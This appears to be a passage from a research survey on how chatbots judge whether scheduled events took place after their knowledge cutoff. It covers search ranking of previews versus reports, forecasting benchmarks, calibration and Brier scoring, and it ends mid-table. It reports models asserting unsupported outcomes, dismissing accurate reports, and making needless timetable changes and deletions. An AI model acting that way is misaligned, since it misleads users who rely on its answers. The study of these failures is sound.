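A guess that is off by a year therefore scores higher than an answer that doubts the event will happen. This suits the task, which assumes the event happens and asks only when. The trained model averaged 0.778 on real news from August 2024 to February 2025, ahead of the far larger DeepSeek-R1 at 0.750. But the items come from news coverage, where cancelled events are rare, and another model invented some of the training items for the later months, which were dated as if they were real. The model can't learn from these scores that plans can fail. If it answered ordinary questions the same way, it would give a date for the council's vote even after the council had cancelled it.

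Many of the "future" items are also reports written after the event, not previews. One test headline reads "The Olympics, a Triumph of Ambition, Lift France From Its Gloom". A journalist could write that only after the Paris Games, but the prompt presents the event as still to come. The model correctly answers August 2024 by treating a report of an outcome as evidence about the future. Tense is the best clue for telling a preview from a report, but it doesn't help in this task.

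In a final stage, Liu, Han and colleagues asked the model to write news for future months "not as a prediction from the present". It produced, for example, a story about technology shares under pressure in January 2025. They did no training on this task, but the stories show what such training data would look like. An unlabeled collection of them would present false and unsupported events as fact.

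### Past events recast as forecasts

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, turned events with known results back into open questions. They took 12,378 questions that were settled between June 2025 and March 2026 on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. A large model, Kimi-K2.5, researched each question with a search engine. The usual prompt described the event as one that "has already occurred or is currently unfolding". The new prompt gave a date three days before the question was settled and included the sentence "This event has not yet occurred." A filter removed search results published after that date.

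The filter kept later information out of most research records. In a sample of 200 records made with it, 177 contained no later information, compared with 14 of 200 made without it. The prompt had little effect by itself. With search unrestricted, Kimi was right 84.6% of the time when told in the prompt that the event was still ahead, and 83.6% when not told this. The small difference is mildly reassuring, because some of these events may have taken place well before the website settled the question, and a model that fully accepted the prompt as true would have to explain away accurate reports of them.

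Cai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on about 11,000 of these records, mixed with general search tasks, and tested them on questions settled in May 2026. The models answered with probabilities. The *Brier score* measures their error as the average of (probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better.

| Training data | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
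|---|---|---|
| General search tasks only | 0.434 | 0.437 |
| With forecasts, later pages visible | 0.317 | 0.256 |
| With forecasts, later pages removed | 0.255 | 0.200 |
| *Always answering 50%* | *0.250* | *0.250* |

Removing later pages clearly improved the training data. Even so, the smaller model did slightly worse than a program that always answers 50%, while the larger model did better than that program.

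This training rewards a model for imitating a careful forecaster, who looks for background and gives a probability instead of announcing a result. That is a good habit before an event is due. After the due date, the model should first look for a report of the outcome, but a model that has learned only to forecast might give odds on a vote whose result has already been reported. The general search tasks in the mixture, which have answers to find, should counteract this. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the trained models could tell the two situations apart.

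### Ignoring an outcome and lacking one

Ding and colleagues did not test models smaller than the two Qwen versions because many such models retain too little information about events after a cutoff. The researchers write that keeping to a cutoff is "trivial" without that information. This is true of leakage, since a model can't leak what it never learned. But such a model can still invent an outcome, which is the more likely failure when someone asks about recent news.

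Critique training may also help with this. It encourages wording such as "was scheduled for" and "I don't know", which is often correct when the outcome is unknown. A model trained on thousands of objections to writing "began" instead of "was due to begin" may use such verbs more carefully in general.

The reason for doubt is that the dates point the other way. In the training data, the event always comes after the date in the prompt when the critic objects to it as a future event. A model can learn to compare the two dates and hedge if the event is later. Apply that rule to a question about the council's vote, asked on Monday 9 March by someone whose chatbot has read only Wednesday's preview:

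| | Critique training | The council's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the prompt | Before the event | After the due date |
| What the model knows | The outcome | Only the plan |
| What comparing dates suggests | "It is scheduled" | "It took place" |
| What the evidence supports | "It is scheduled" | "It was due on Friday" |

The comparison gives the right answer in the first case, but in the second it gives an unsupported claim that the event happened. To avoid that, a model has to detect that it has no report of the outcome, and published critique training does not require this.

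None of these studies tested the carry-over directly. The nearest evidence comes from Cai and colleagues, who trained models on past events with the results hidden. The models then gave better probabilities for outcomes they could not have known. But the questions were still open at the dates in the prompts, so the result concerns forecasting rather than whether a model admits it doesn't know the outcome of an event that should be over. Training models specifically to decline, using pairs of better and worse answers, made two models better at declining and a third worse. If direct training is that unreliable, there is little reason to rely on indirect training.

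A more direct approach would give each training item two dates, one for the question and one for the latest evidence. The prompt could contain Wednesday's preview, say that today is Monday 9 March, and ask whether the council voted. The critic would reject both "yes" and "no" and accept "it was due on Friday, but I have no report of it". A matching item would add Saturday's report of the vote, and the critic would then reject the same cautious answer. A third would instead add a notice that the council had dropped the vote. The model couldn't get all three right by relying on the dates or a habit of caution, so it would have to base its answers on the evidence.

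## Retrieving evidence that an event took place

A chatbot that has only Wednesday's preview of the council's vote can search for Saturday's report. *LiveNewsBench* found that allowing up to five searches and five page visits raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's V3.2, in its reasoning mode, from 10% to 84.5% on 200 questions about events of late 2025. But those questions are about details of events that happened, so a page on the right subject often contains the answer. When the question is whether a scheduled event took place, the pages on the right subject include previews, which were written too early to contain the answer.

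### The decision to search

Chatbots don't search for every question, because live search costs money and slows the answer. An automated router decides when to search, using the question's wording and context, and CJR notes that the companies don't disclose how. The router may wrongly treat the training data as sufficient. It may also misclassify the user's intent. After Perplexity denied that Maduro had been captured, its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on the answer. If it flagged the question because the event sounded unlikely, it reduced checking on a question that needed extra checking.

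Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, measured how much the user's request affects whether a model discovers that an event took place. They collected deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' stated cutoffs, and wrote a direct and an indirect request about each. For example, the direct request asks whether Anne Hidalgo is currently mayor of Paris. The indirect one asks which leaders of European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities, and a model fails if it recommends Hidalgo, who left office on 28 March. They kept an indirect request only if the model had recommended that person three times out of three with search off, so a model that left the name out with search on had probably discovered the change.

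The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models used their own search tools and a high reasoning effort.

| Model | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Departures, direct | Departures, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 96.0 | 85.7 |
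| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 91.0 | 74.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 34.5 | 89.6 | 72.2 |

At low effort, even a direct question was not always enough. Qwen3.7-Max acknowledged only 21% of the deaths.

Phukan and colleagues also ran every model with a shared search tool that recorded its queries. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths followed no search or only unrelated searches. The system prompt gave the date, the model's cutoff and an instruction to search before answering questions that might depend on time, so these lines don't guarantee a search. Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the search for 68% of the indirect requests about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it made two or more searches, it was right almost 80% of the time.

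People often ask about scheduled events indirectly too. For example, someone might ask for help with a letter thanking the council for passing its budget, without asking whether the budget passed. The gaps were usually smaller for departures from office than for deaths, so models may check more readily when an event has a known date. But nobody has run this experiment on scheduled events.

### Why the preview can come up first

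Search programs rank pages largely by how well their text matches the query. The query "council budget vote Friday 6 March" matches a preview of the meeting almost word for word. A report of the outcome may be headlined "Council tax to rise by 4%" and mention the vote in its third paragraph.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of outdated facts in *HoH*. They compared monthly versions of Wikipedia from 2024, turned the changed facts into 96,124 questions, and put both old and new versions of the articles into a search engine. With ordinary ranking, the top five results included the current answer for 87% of the questions tested and an outdated one for 88%. Marking down older pages reduced the share with an outdated answer to 50%, but also reduced the share with the current answer to 70%. Two versions of a Wikipedia article are nearly identical, so neither has much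 advantage in wording, whereas a preview of an event often does.

Marking down older pages works only if their dates are right. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, warns that a page often keeps its original publication date after someone has added newer material, as in a live blog. Its system therefore uses a second model to judge each result by its text, ignoring the stated date. Old text can also carry a new date. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) asked web agents whether the US transport department had listed any new road-safety grants in a certain period. Gemini 3 Pro found a "last updated" stamp from that period on the current page and answered on that basis without further checks. Depending on the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 either looked up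 archived copies of the page or concluded that it couldn't tell.

A search service may also give the model a stored copy of a page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested four services on 90 public pages, counting an answer as stale only if it disagreed with the page while a control answer agreed. Anthropic's service gave 20 stale answers, against 3 mistakes in the control. The results for xAI (12 against 4), Google (17 against 13) and OpenAI (10 against 9) were inconclusive, and those three services' answers didn't show when they had fetched a page. Anthropic's replies included the fetch time, so a user could see that an "upcoming" event came from last week's copy.

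### Checking whether a conference took place

Suppose that on Monday 22 June 2026 someone asks a chatbot, "How did the Northern Soils Conference in Leeds go?" The conference and the three pages that the chatbot retrieves are invented for this example.

| Page | Date shown | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' website | Updated 18 June | "The conference will take place in Leeds on 10–12 June. Registration opens on 1 February." |
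| University notice | 29 May | "Because of flooding at the venue, the conference will now take place in York on 17–19 June." |
| Local newspaper | 17 June | "Three hundred soil scientists gathered in York this morning for the opening of their annual conference." |

The chatbot, or the program around it, can check the outcome in this order:

1. *Decide whether the question needs a search.* It does if the event was due after the knowledge cutoff or in the last few months before it. The user's assumption that the conference took place is no reason to skip the search.
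2. *Fix the question date.* On 22 June, the original dates have passed. If the user had asked what people knew on 1 June, the chatbot should leave out later pages. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents, found that they sometimes used current web data even when the task set an earlier cutoff.
3. *Search for the outcome as well as the event.* The conference's name, city and dates will bring up mainly previews. Another query should use words that a report would contain, such as "opened" or "attended", and leave out the city in case it changed.
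4. *Search for a postponement or cancellation.* Queries with "postponed", "cancelled" and "new venue" should find the university's notice. The chatbot should then open the pages, because a search snippet can easily omit a notice. In *LiveNewsBench*, Gemini 3 Pro made 3.4 searches per question on average but opened only 0.6 pages.
5. *Keep each source's date.* The record should include the date shown, the date that the text implies and the time of retrieval. The organisers' text treats 1 February as still to come, so someone wrote it before then, whatever the stamp.
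6. *Prefer reports written after the due date.* This means the latest due date, here 17 June. An article of 13 June would come after the original dates but before the conference.
7. *Resolve conflicts.* The notice explains why one page has Leeds and another has York. The newspaper then confirms that the new plan went ahead.

The chatbot can now answer that the conference moved to York and opened there on 17 June, but that it found no report of how the conference went. Without the newspaper article, it could say only that the organisers had moved the event to York. With only the organisers' website, it could say that the conference was due in Leeds on 10–12 June. A program that picked the source with the newest date would use that website and describe a conference in Leeds that never took place.

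*CruxBench* (2026) settles forecasting questions with a strict version of the last steps. A model must rely on explicit evidence, count only events inside the stated period, and return "unresolvable" if it can't settle a conflict between sources. The usual research prompt in the experiment by Cai and colleagues usefully tells the model to treat its own knowledge as potentially outdated, but it would be less suitable because it is worded as if the event took place.

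### Dated evidence in the prompt

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FreshQA questions and a simple way to answer them, called FreshPrompt. FreshPrompt sends the question to Google and copies up to ten results into the prompt, each with its source, date, title and a snippet. The results are listed from oldest to newest, after five worked examples of how to reason over such a list. With FreshPrompt, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions rose from 28.6% to 75.6%, when answers containing any false or outdated statement were counted as wrong.

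Most of the gain came from having evidence at all. GPT-4 reached 61.4% with one result in the prompt instead of ten. The order of the results mattered much less. Given only snippets, GPT-4 scored 74.8% with the results in date order, 74.0% in Google's order and 72.4% in random order.

Vu and colleagues also told the models to check whether the question had a valid premise. One false-premise question in FreshQA is about the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 answered 60% of these questions correctly, up from 36%, but its accuracy on questions with valid premises fell from 63% to 27%. GPT-4 gained six percentage points on false premises and lost three on valid ones. A developer who adds this instruction to catch cancelled events should also measure how often it makes the model deny real events.

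Ouyang and colleagues measured how one outdated page affects a model's answers. Their prompt gave the current date, the date each page was last changed and an instruction to prefer the newest information. Given one page containing the current answer and two irrelevant pages, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% incorrectly, and expressed uncertainty about the rest. When an outdated page replaced one of the irrelevant pages, it answered 81% correctly and 14% incorrectly.

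The best order for the retrieved pages differed between models. Given one current and one outdated page, Llama 70B was right 90% of the time with the current page first and 75% with it last. Qwen2.5 7B was right 42% of the time with the current page first and 70% with it last. FreshPrompt's order would therefore work well for only one of these models.

### Scoring time as well as relevance

Researchers have built the date into the search itself in several ways. *It's About Time* (2024) added a term to each document's relevance score that grows as the gap between the question's date and the document's date shrinks. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) gives documents a half-life, by default 14 days:

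```
score = 0.7 x similarity + 0.3 x 0.5^(age in days / 14)
```

The table applies this formula to the conference pages, using invented similarities and counting ages back from 22 June. The last column dates the organisers' website to 31 January, the latest date consistent with its text.

| Page | Similarity | Score with date shown | Score with date implied by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' website | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
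| University notice | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Local newspaper | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The outdated preview ranks first if the program dates the page by its timestamp and last if it dates the page by its text. The formula also can't rank a page that the search hasn't retrieved. The newest relevant document was often not among the closest matches in meaning, so the developers scored every document in their collection for the evaluation, which would be impractical for the web.

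A half-life also works poorly for older events, because a year after the conference the recency bonus would be close to zero for both previews and reports. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) instead gives full credit to items dated inside a target period and less to those further outside it. If the period runs from the event's due date to the date of the question, even a preview published the day before the due date loses some credit. *Re3* (2025) distinguishes the time the user asks about, the time the text discusses and the document's own date. It learns how much weight to give to time, because choosing the newest document can return one about the wrong period, while matching only the period in the question can leave out later corrections.

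The best weight to give time varies by benchmark. *TEMPS* (2026) performed best with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 on three different benchmarks. Weighting time too heavily can bring up irrelevant pages. In an example from *Q-TIE* (2026), a time-aware search program relied too heavily on the year 1926 and returned a document about a different kind of subject.

Finding better passages doesn't always lead to better answers. *TempRetriever* (2025), which combines a text's date and meaning in one numerical representation, found a suitable passage among its top 100 results for 86.2% of questions about old American newspapers, compared with 83.5% for a similar program that didn't use dates. But in *Q-TIE*'s tests on other questions, a system that used TempRetriever answered 33.8% correctly, compared with 32.9% for one that used Contriever, an ordinary search program. A system that used a time-sensitive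 version of Contriever answered 42.3% correctly.

Some systems check whether they have enough evidence before they answer. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) adds up five measures and accepts text on the right subject if the total is at least 0.55. A preview of a conference could score at least 0.75, with 0.35 for containing all the important words in the question, 0.25 for being the best match and 0.15 for mentioning the right date. For scheduled events, the check should instead require a page written after the scheduled date and reporting what happened.

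### When the pages disagree

A model can retrieve the right page and still be misled by another. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* tested 13 models on 144 questions about changing facts. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%. To explain the remaining errors, the researchers reran the two best models with only the pages that contained the answer, and then with other pages added. The main problem was that the added pages misled a model that had answered correctly without them.

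The researchers then controlled which misleading pages GPT-5.4-mini received. The last column shows the results after a reasoning model removed pages it judged irrelevant or unreliable.

| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy, all pages | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Right pages only | 70.8% | – |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 52.8% |
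| With republished and invented reports added | 43.1% | 57.6% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% |

Outdated pages alone did little harm, because the model could do well by choosing the newest page. That strategy fails with a republished report, as it does with the organisers' updated website. Filtering helped most against republished and invented reports, but it is not a safe default, because it lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 34.8% to 19.8% on the same pages.

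The models relied heavily on labels. When the researchers exchanged the dates of right and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Exchanging the web addresses of right and unreliable pages lowered it by 23.6 points. (The unreliable pages had addresses such as totally-real-news.info, so the real web would offer weaker clues.)

Another approach is to have several models read the same evidence. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models up to ten dated sources on each of 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, and had them decide whether each event had happened. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because confident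 models with wrong answers persuaded the others. On the 47% of questions where all three independently agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota suggests having people decide the remaining questions. A chatbot could instead hedge its answers to those questions.

Bosse and colleagues' web agents did better, though on different questions. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro investigated each of 1,499 possible events from late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 examined the 131 they disagreed on. An expert checked 100 of the decisions and found four errors. Always answering "no" would have matched about 71% of the agents' decisions, so they were doing much more than guessing. When a question asked whether a large institution had carried out an announced intention within three months, the answer was almost always "no", so a model should not treat such an intention like a fixed date.

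### Plans that change in conversation

A personal assistant has to make similar judgements from a user's messages, in which people propose, reschedule and abandon plans. *ProEvent*, published in July 2026, tests whether models can keep a timetable up to date from group and private chats. Its developers used a language model to write 1,249 chats about events such as meetings and hikes, then mixed in irrelevant messages and failed attempts to arrange something. At each step, the model being tested can add, change or delete events, or do nothing.

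Most of the models intervened too often. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the timetable at 96.5% of the steps where no change was needed, and failed to act at 21.9% of the steps where a change was needed. GPT-5.1 made changes at only 24% of the steps that needed none, but it got the complete timetable right in 26.7% of cases, compared with 90.5% for people.

Models also deleted events on weak evidence. Most of DeepSeek-V3.2's deletions were wrong, whereas 77% of GPT-5.1's and 97% of DeepSeek-R1's were correct. R1 still made 47% of the deletions it should have made, only about seven percentage points fewer than V3.2. Some errors came from misjudging whose timetable it was. For example, when a user called Jerry said that he would no longer attend an activity, models often removed his name from the participants but left the activity in his timetable.

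A prompt that told DeepSeek-V3.2 to consider whether a change was necessary before making one greatly reduced the overreaction. In the paper's results table, needless interventions fell from 96.5% to 26.5%, although the figures in its text are 93.4% and 40.8%. The table also shows that the model overlooked fewer necessary changes (8.5%, down from 21.9%) and that 99.5% of its deletions were correct. A search system could use a similar check before it reports a cancellation, and require an explicit notice from someone with the power to cancel.

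### What good retrieval leaves open

Even a careful search may find nothing. The Gemini agents wrongly settled a question about whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. They found no reports of it, but the answer was in a database they would have had to search directly. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model concluded from failed searches that a real accident was fabricated, although English-language media may not have covered it. A chatbot should record such a result as "no report found". The more coverage an event would normally get, the more this result should lower the chatbot's confidence that it happened.

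A report dated after an event was due to happen can also be wrong. The Chicago Daily Tribune printed "Dewey Defeats Truman" on its front page of 3 November 1948, the day after an election that Truman won. A check that only compared dates would accept that page. Other outlets can repeat an early mistake, so ten matching articles may all depend on one source. For a result that matters, the chatbot should look for an official announcement or a later report. If it finds neither, it should say when its source was published.

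Finally, a model may have the right evidence and still reject it. In some of the failures that Phukan and colleagues examined, the search results showed that a person had died or left office, but the model recommended that person anyway. In the study of short videos, a model that judged them by their content alone dismissed the real accident as "highly improbable". It labelled another case suspicious partly because it treated 29 February 2024 as a date that did not exist. More searching won't correct a model that rejects accurate reports, so developers should also test it with a report of the outcome already in the prompt.

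## Answering when the outcome is unknown

A chatbot may search carefully for the result of the council's vote and find nothing. It then can't honestly tell the user that the council voted or that it didn't, because it has no evidence for either claim.

Stating an outcome as fact implies that somebody reported it, even if the outcome was very likely. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can say, before checking the draw, that the ticket has almost certainly lost. If they say "it lost", listeners will assume that they have seen the winning number. Similarly, if a language model states the result of last Friday's vote as fact, the user may repeat it or not bother to check. The statement can mislead the user whether or not the model can intend to deceive anyone.

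### Four answers about the vote

Suppose that on Monday 9 March the chatbot has only Wednesday's preview. It could answer in four ways.

| Answer | Wording | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "The council voted on the budget on Friday." | Probably true, but looks just like a fact that the chatbot has checked |
| Denial | "The council didn't vote on Friday." | Probably false, and needs a notice that the council dropped or moved the vote |
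| Bare refusal | "I can't say whether the council voted." | True, but leaves out everything the chatbot does know |
| Qualified statement | "The council scheduled the vote for Friday 6 March. I have no report from after that date. Such votes usually go ahead, so it probably took place." | Gives the plan, the gap in the evidence and the likelihood |

By itself, the first sentence of the qualified statement, "the vote was due on Friday", can suggest that something went wrong, because people say that a train was due at nine when it hasn't come. The last sentence removes that suggestion, but "probably" is justified only if the lack of a report is unsurprising.

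### What an empty search is worth

How much a failed search should lower the chatbot's confidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose that nine in ten scheduled votes take place. If a vote took place, a search finds a report of it 95% of the time. If it didn't, the search still turns up a false report 2% of the time. For 1,000 votes, these invented figures give:

```
                     report found   nothing found   total
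took place                855             45          900
did not take place          2             98          100
all votes                 857            143        1,000
```

The search found nothing for 143 votes, 45 of which took place, so an empty search lowers the chance that a vote took place from 90% to about 31%. Finding a report raises it to 99.8% (855 of 857).

Now suppose the vote was due just before the model's knowledge cutoff and the model can't search. Its training data might contain a report of only 10% of the votes that took place. It would then have no report for 810 of the 900 real votes and 98 of the others, so the chance that the vote took place is still 810/908, or about 89%. Whether a missing report means the vote probably didn't happen therefore depends on how likely the model would be to have a report if it did.

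These results depend heavily on the starting figures. If 97% of votes take place instead of 90%, an empty search leaves the chance at 62%, and the answer changes from "probably not" to "more likely than not". If the search program mistook a preview for a report for half of the votes that never took place, finding a "report" would raise the chance only from 90% to 94%. Repeating the search with the same program doesn't help much, since it will tend to miss the same pages.

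A chatbot will rarely have good enough estimates of these figures to give a user a number like "31%", but it can still tell the user that a report would be expected by now and that it found none.

### How often scheduled events take place

For some famous events, the starting figure is easy to count.

| Event | Scheduled | Took place | In the planned year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections, 1788 to 2024 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
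| Eurovision Song Contests, 1956 to 2025 | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Summer Olympics, 1896 to 2024 | 33 | 30 | 29 |

The Olympics have taken place on schedule close to nine times in ten, as in the example, but that average is a poor guide to any particular Games. The world wars stopped the Games of 1916, 1940 and 1944, and the pandemic delayed Tokyo's by a year. In peacetime and without a pandemic, the Games have always taken place on schedule. Even a perfect record doesn't make the next event certain. An old rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace adds one success and one failure to the count before calculating the success rate, which gives the next presidential election a 98% chance of taking place.

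None of these rates should be used for a council vote, because a council can postpone a vote far more easily than a country can postpone an election. The council's own agendas and minutes would be a better source, since they show both the votes it planned and the votes it held. News archives would give too high a rate because they are biased towards events that occur.

Questions in forecasting contests, by contrast, seem to end in "no" more often than "yes". In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) took 692 questions from a prediction market used by Google employees, and 434 (63%) ended in "no". They suggest this is typical of such collections because questions must be very specific to be worth scoring, and specific conditions are harder to meet. "Will the council vote on Friday?" and "Will the council approve a tax rise of more than 4% by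 Friday?" concern the same meeting, but the second is much more likely to end in "no". A model that learned from such questions to expect "no" could start denying that ordinary scheduled events took place.

### Scoring a stated probability

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often statements made with that confidence are true. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 votes a 90% chance of having taken place, about 90 of them should have. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

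Good calibration can be almost worthless, though. A model that answers "90%" about every vote is perfectly calibrated in the example above, and it gives no help in telling which votes the council dropped. The Brier score, an average of squared errors, also rewards telling the events apart. For the same 1,000 votes:

| Answer | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.250 |
| "It took place" (100%) every time | 0.100 |
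| 90% every time | 0.090 |
| 99.8% if a search finds a report, 31% if not | 0.033 |

Searching makes a large difference to the Brier score. But honestly giving a 90% probability that the vote took place scores only slightly better than claiming every time that it did. The Brier score therefore hardly penalises unsupported claims when most events go ahead, and a developer who cares about these claims has to count them separately.

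A model can also seem skilled at forecasting when its bias happens to favor the correct answers. Pratt and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2, whose training data ran to July 2022, for the probability of each of 78 events, and compared its answers with the market's.

| Brier score | Market | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| Events that happened | 0.259 | 0.341 |
| Events that did not happen | 0.090 | 0.050 |
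| Average of the two groups | 0.175 | 0.196 |

PaLM 2 seemed to beat the market mainly because it gave low probabilities and most of the events didn't happen. When Pratt and colleagues reworded each event as its opposite, the model's average probabilities for the two versions added up to about 86% instead of 100%. A model that predicts that everything will go ahead would look equally skilled on a list of scheduled events.

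Averaging the two groups' scores exposes such a bias, but the average is a bad training target. On the council's votes, the honest answer of 90% would average 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

### Forecasting tests in 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what happened, and a one-point gap is a difference of roughly 1%.

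| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to conclude that the professionals are still better (p = 0.935), though the teams may still differ. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Adding weaker bots to the bot team made it much worse, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08.

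The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports rough equality, this time on the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, disagrees. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that an AI tied to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the news deserves no reaction. It adds that models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites the "large margin" by which Metaculus's professionals lead, but that lead had nearly disappeared by spring 2026.

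The objection about market prices has independent support. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which is itself a forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the results of 527 forecasters up to 11 August and found that 442 did worse than the price they were given and, after a correction for the number of tests, none clearly did better. So a good score on these questions may show little more than a willingness to copy the price, which isn't possible for most council votes because they have no prediction market.

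Accuracy also depends on the subject of the question. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from 2025, 25 in each of six subjects, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets from before each question opened. Here are the shares of correct answers for two of the models.

| Subject | GPT-5, without → with news | GPT-4.1, without → with news |
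|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84% → 84% | 88% → 76% |
| Technology | 68% → 68% | 72% → 64% |
| Politics | 64% → 72% | 72% → 68% |
| Finance | 56% → 60% | 40% → 68% |
| Sports | 52% → 56% | 60% → 56% |
| Entertainment | 52% → 56% | 64% → 44% |

Each question accounts for four percentage points, so the small changes mean little. One of the errors, however, is similar to mistaking a preview for a report. Without news, a model correctly answered no when asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. With headlines that called such a rise "likely", it switched to yes. Karkar and Chopra call this *rumour overweighting*.

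The calibration figures are less reliable than the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time on geopolitics but has a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, each right answer would have added at most 0.25 to the average and each wrong one at most 1, so the score couldn't have been above 0.34. The model probably gave its confidence in "no", and the scoring treated that figure as the chance of "yes".

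Newer models still forecast some events better than others. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five real controversies, with the names replaced and the dates shifted so that the models couldn't recall what had happened. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 points, GPT-5.5's probabilities scored 82 for a dispute over American tariffs but 66 for a conflict between the United States and Iran.

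### From forecasts to ordinary answers

Forecasting contests require a probability, but a chatbot may not give one if a user only asks how Friday's vote went. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the top AI forecasters are also usually specialised systems built by start-ups, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. That lag is short, so lack of forecasting ability is unlikely to be the main obstacle for long.

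The best evidence suggests that models don't express their doubts in ordinary answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question once in full and once with the key name missing, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" They didn't ask the models about confidence. Two people coded whether each reply contained words such as "I think" or "might".

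The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Given one wrong and one right answer at random, someone judging by the hedging would identify the wrong one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When the name was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer in a third of cases. They answered in the rest, and only 6% of those answers mentioned that the name was missing.

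These figures warrant caution. The system prompt asked for concise answers, which discourages hedging, and the models ran with little or no reasoning. The two raters agreed only moderately on the wording at first (a kappa of 0.50), then perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. Sadi and colleagues also planned but didn't run 30 questions about events after the models' cutoffs, which would have been the most relevant here.

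A missing name resembles a missing outcome because in both cases the question looks answerable but the model lacks the information. If models treat the two alike, a model that forecasts well could still tell users that the council voted when it doesn't know whether it did. A developer could test this by asking a model for the probability that each of a set of events happened, then asking about the same events in a user's ordinary words, and counting how often it states as fact something to which it gave a probability of, say, less than 95%.

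The way a yes-or-no question is asked affects how well models answer it. In *Navigating Tomorrow*, Nako and Jatowt (2025) found that older models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, generally did better when asked whether an event was likely than when asked whether it would happen. When also asked for reasons, they recognised more of the real events but accepted more of the invented ones.

### Why guessing pays

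Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess in large part because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that admits its doubts, and developers choose between models partly by such scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

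They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and making wrong answers costly enough to match:

```
right answer    +1
"I don't know"   0
wrong answer    -t / (1 - t)
```

With these scores, answering pays on average only if the chance of being right is above *t*. Take the model near its cutoff, for which the vote has an 89% chance of having taken place:

| Target | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for "It took place" |
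|---|---|---|
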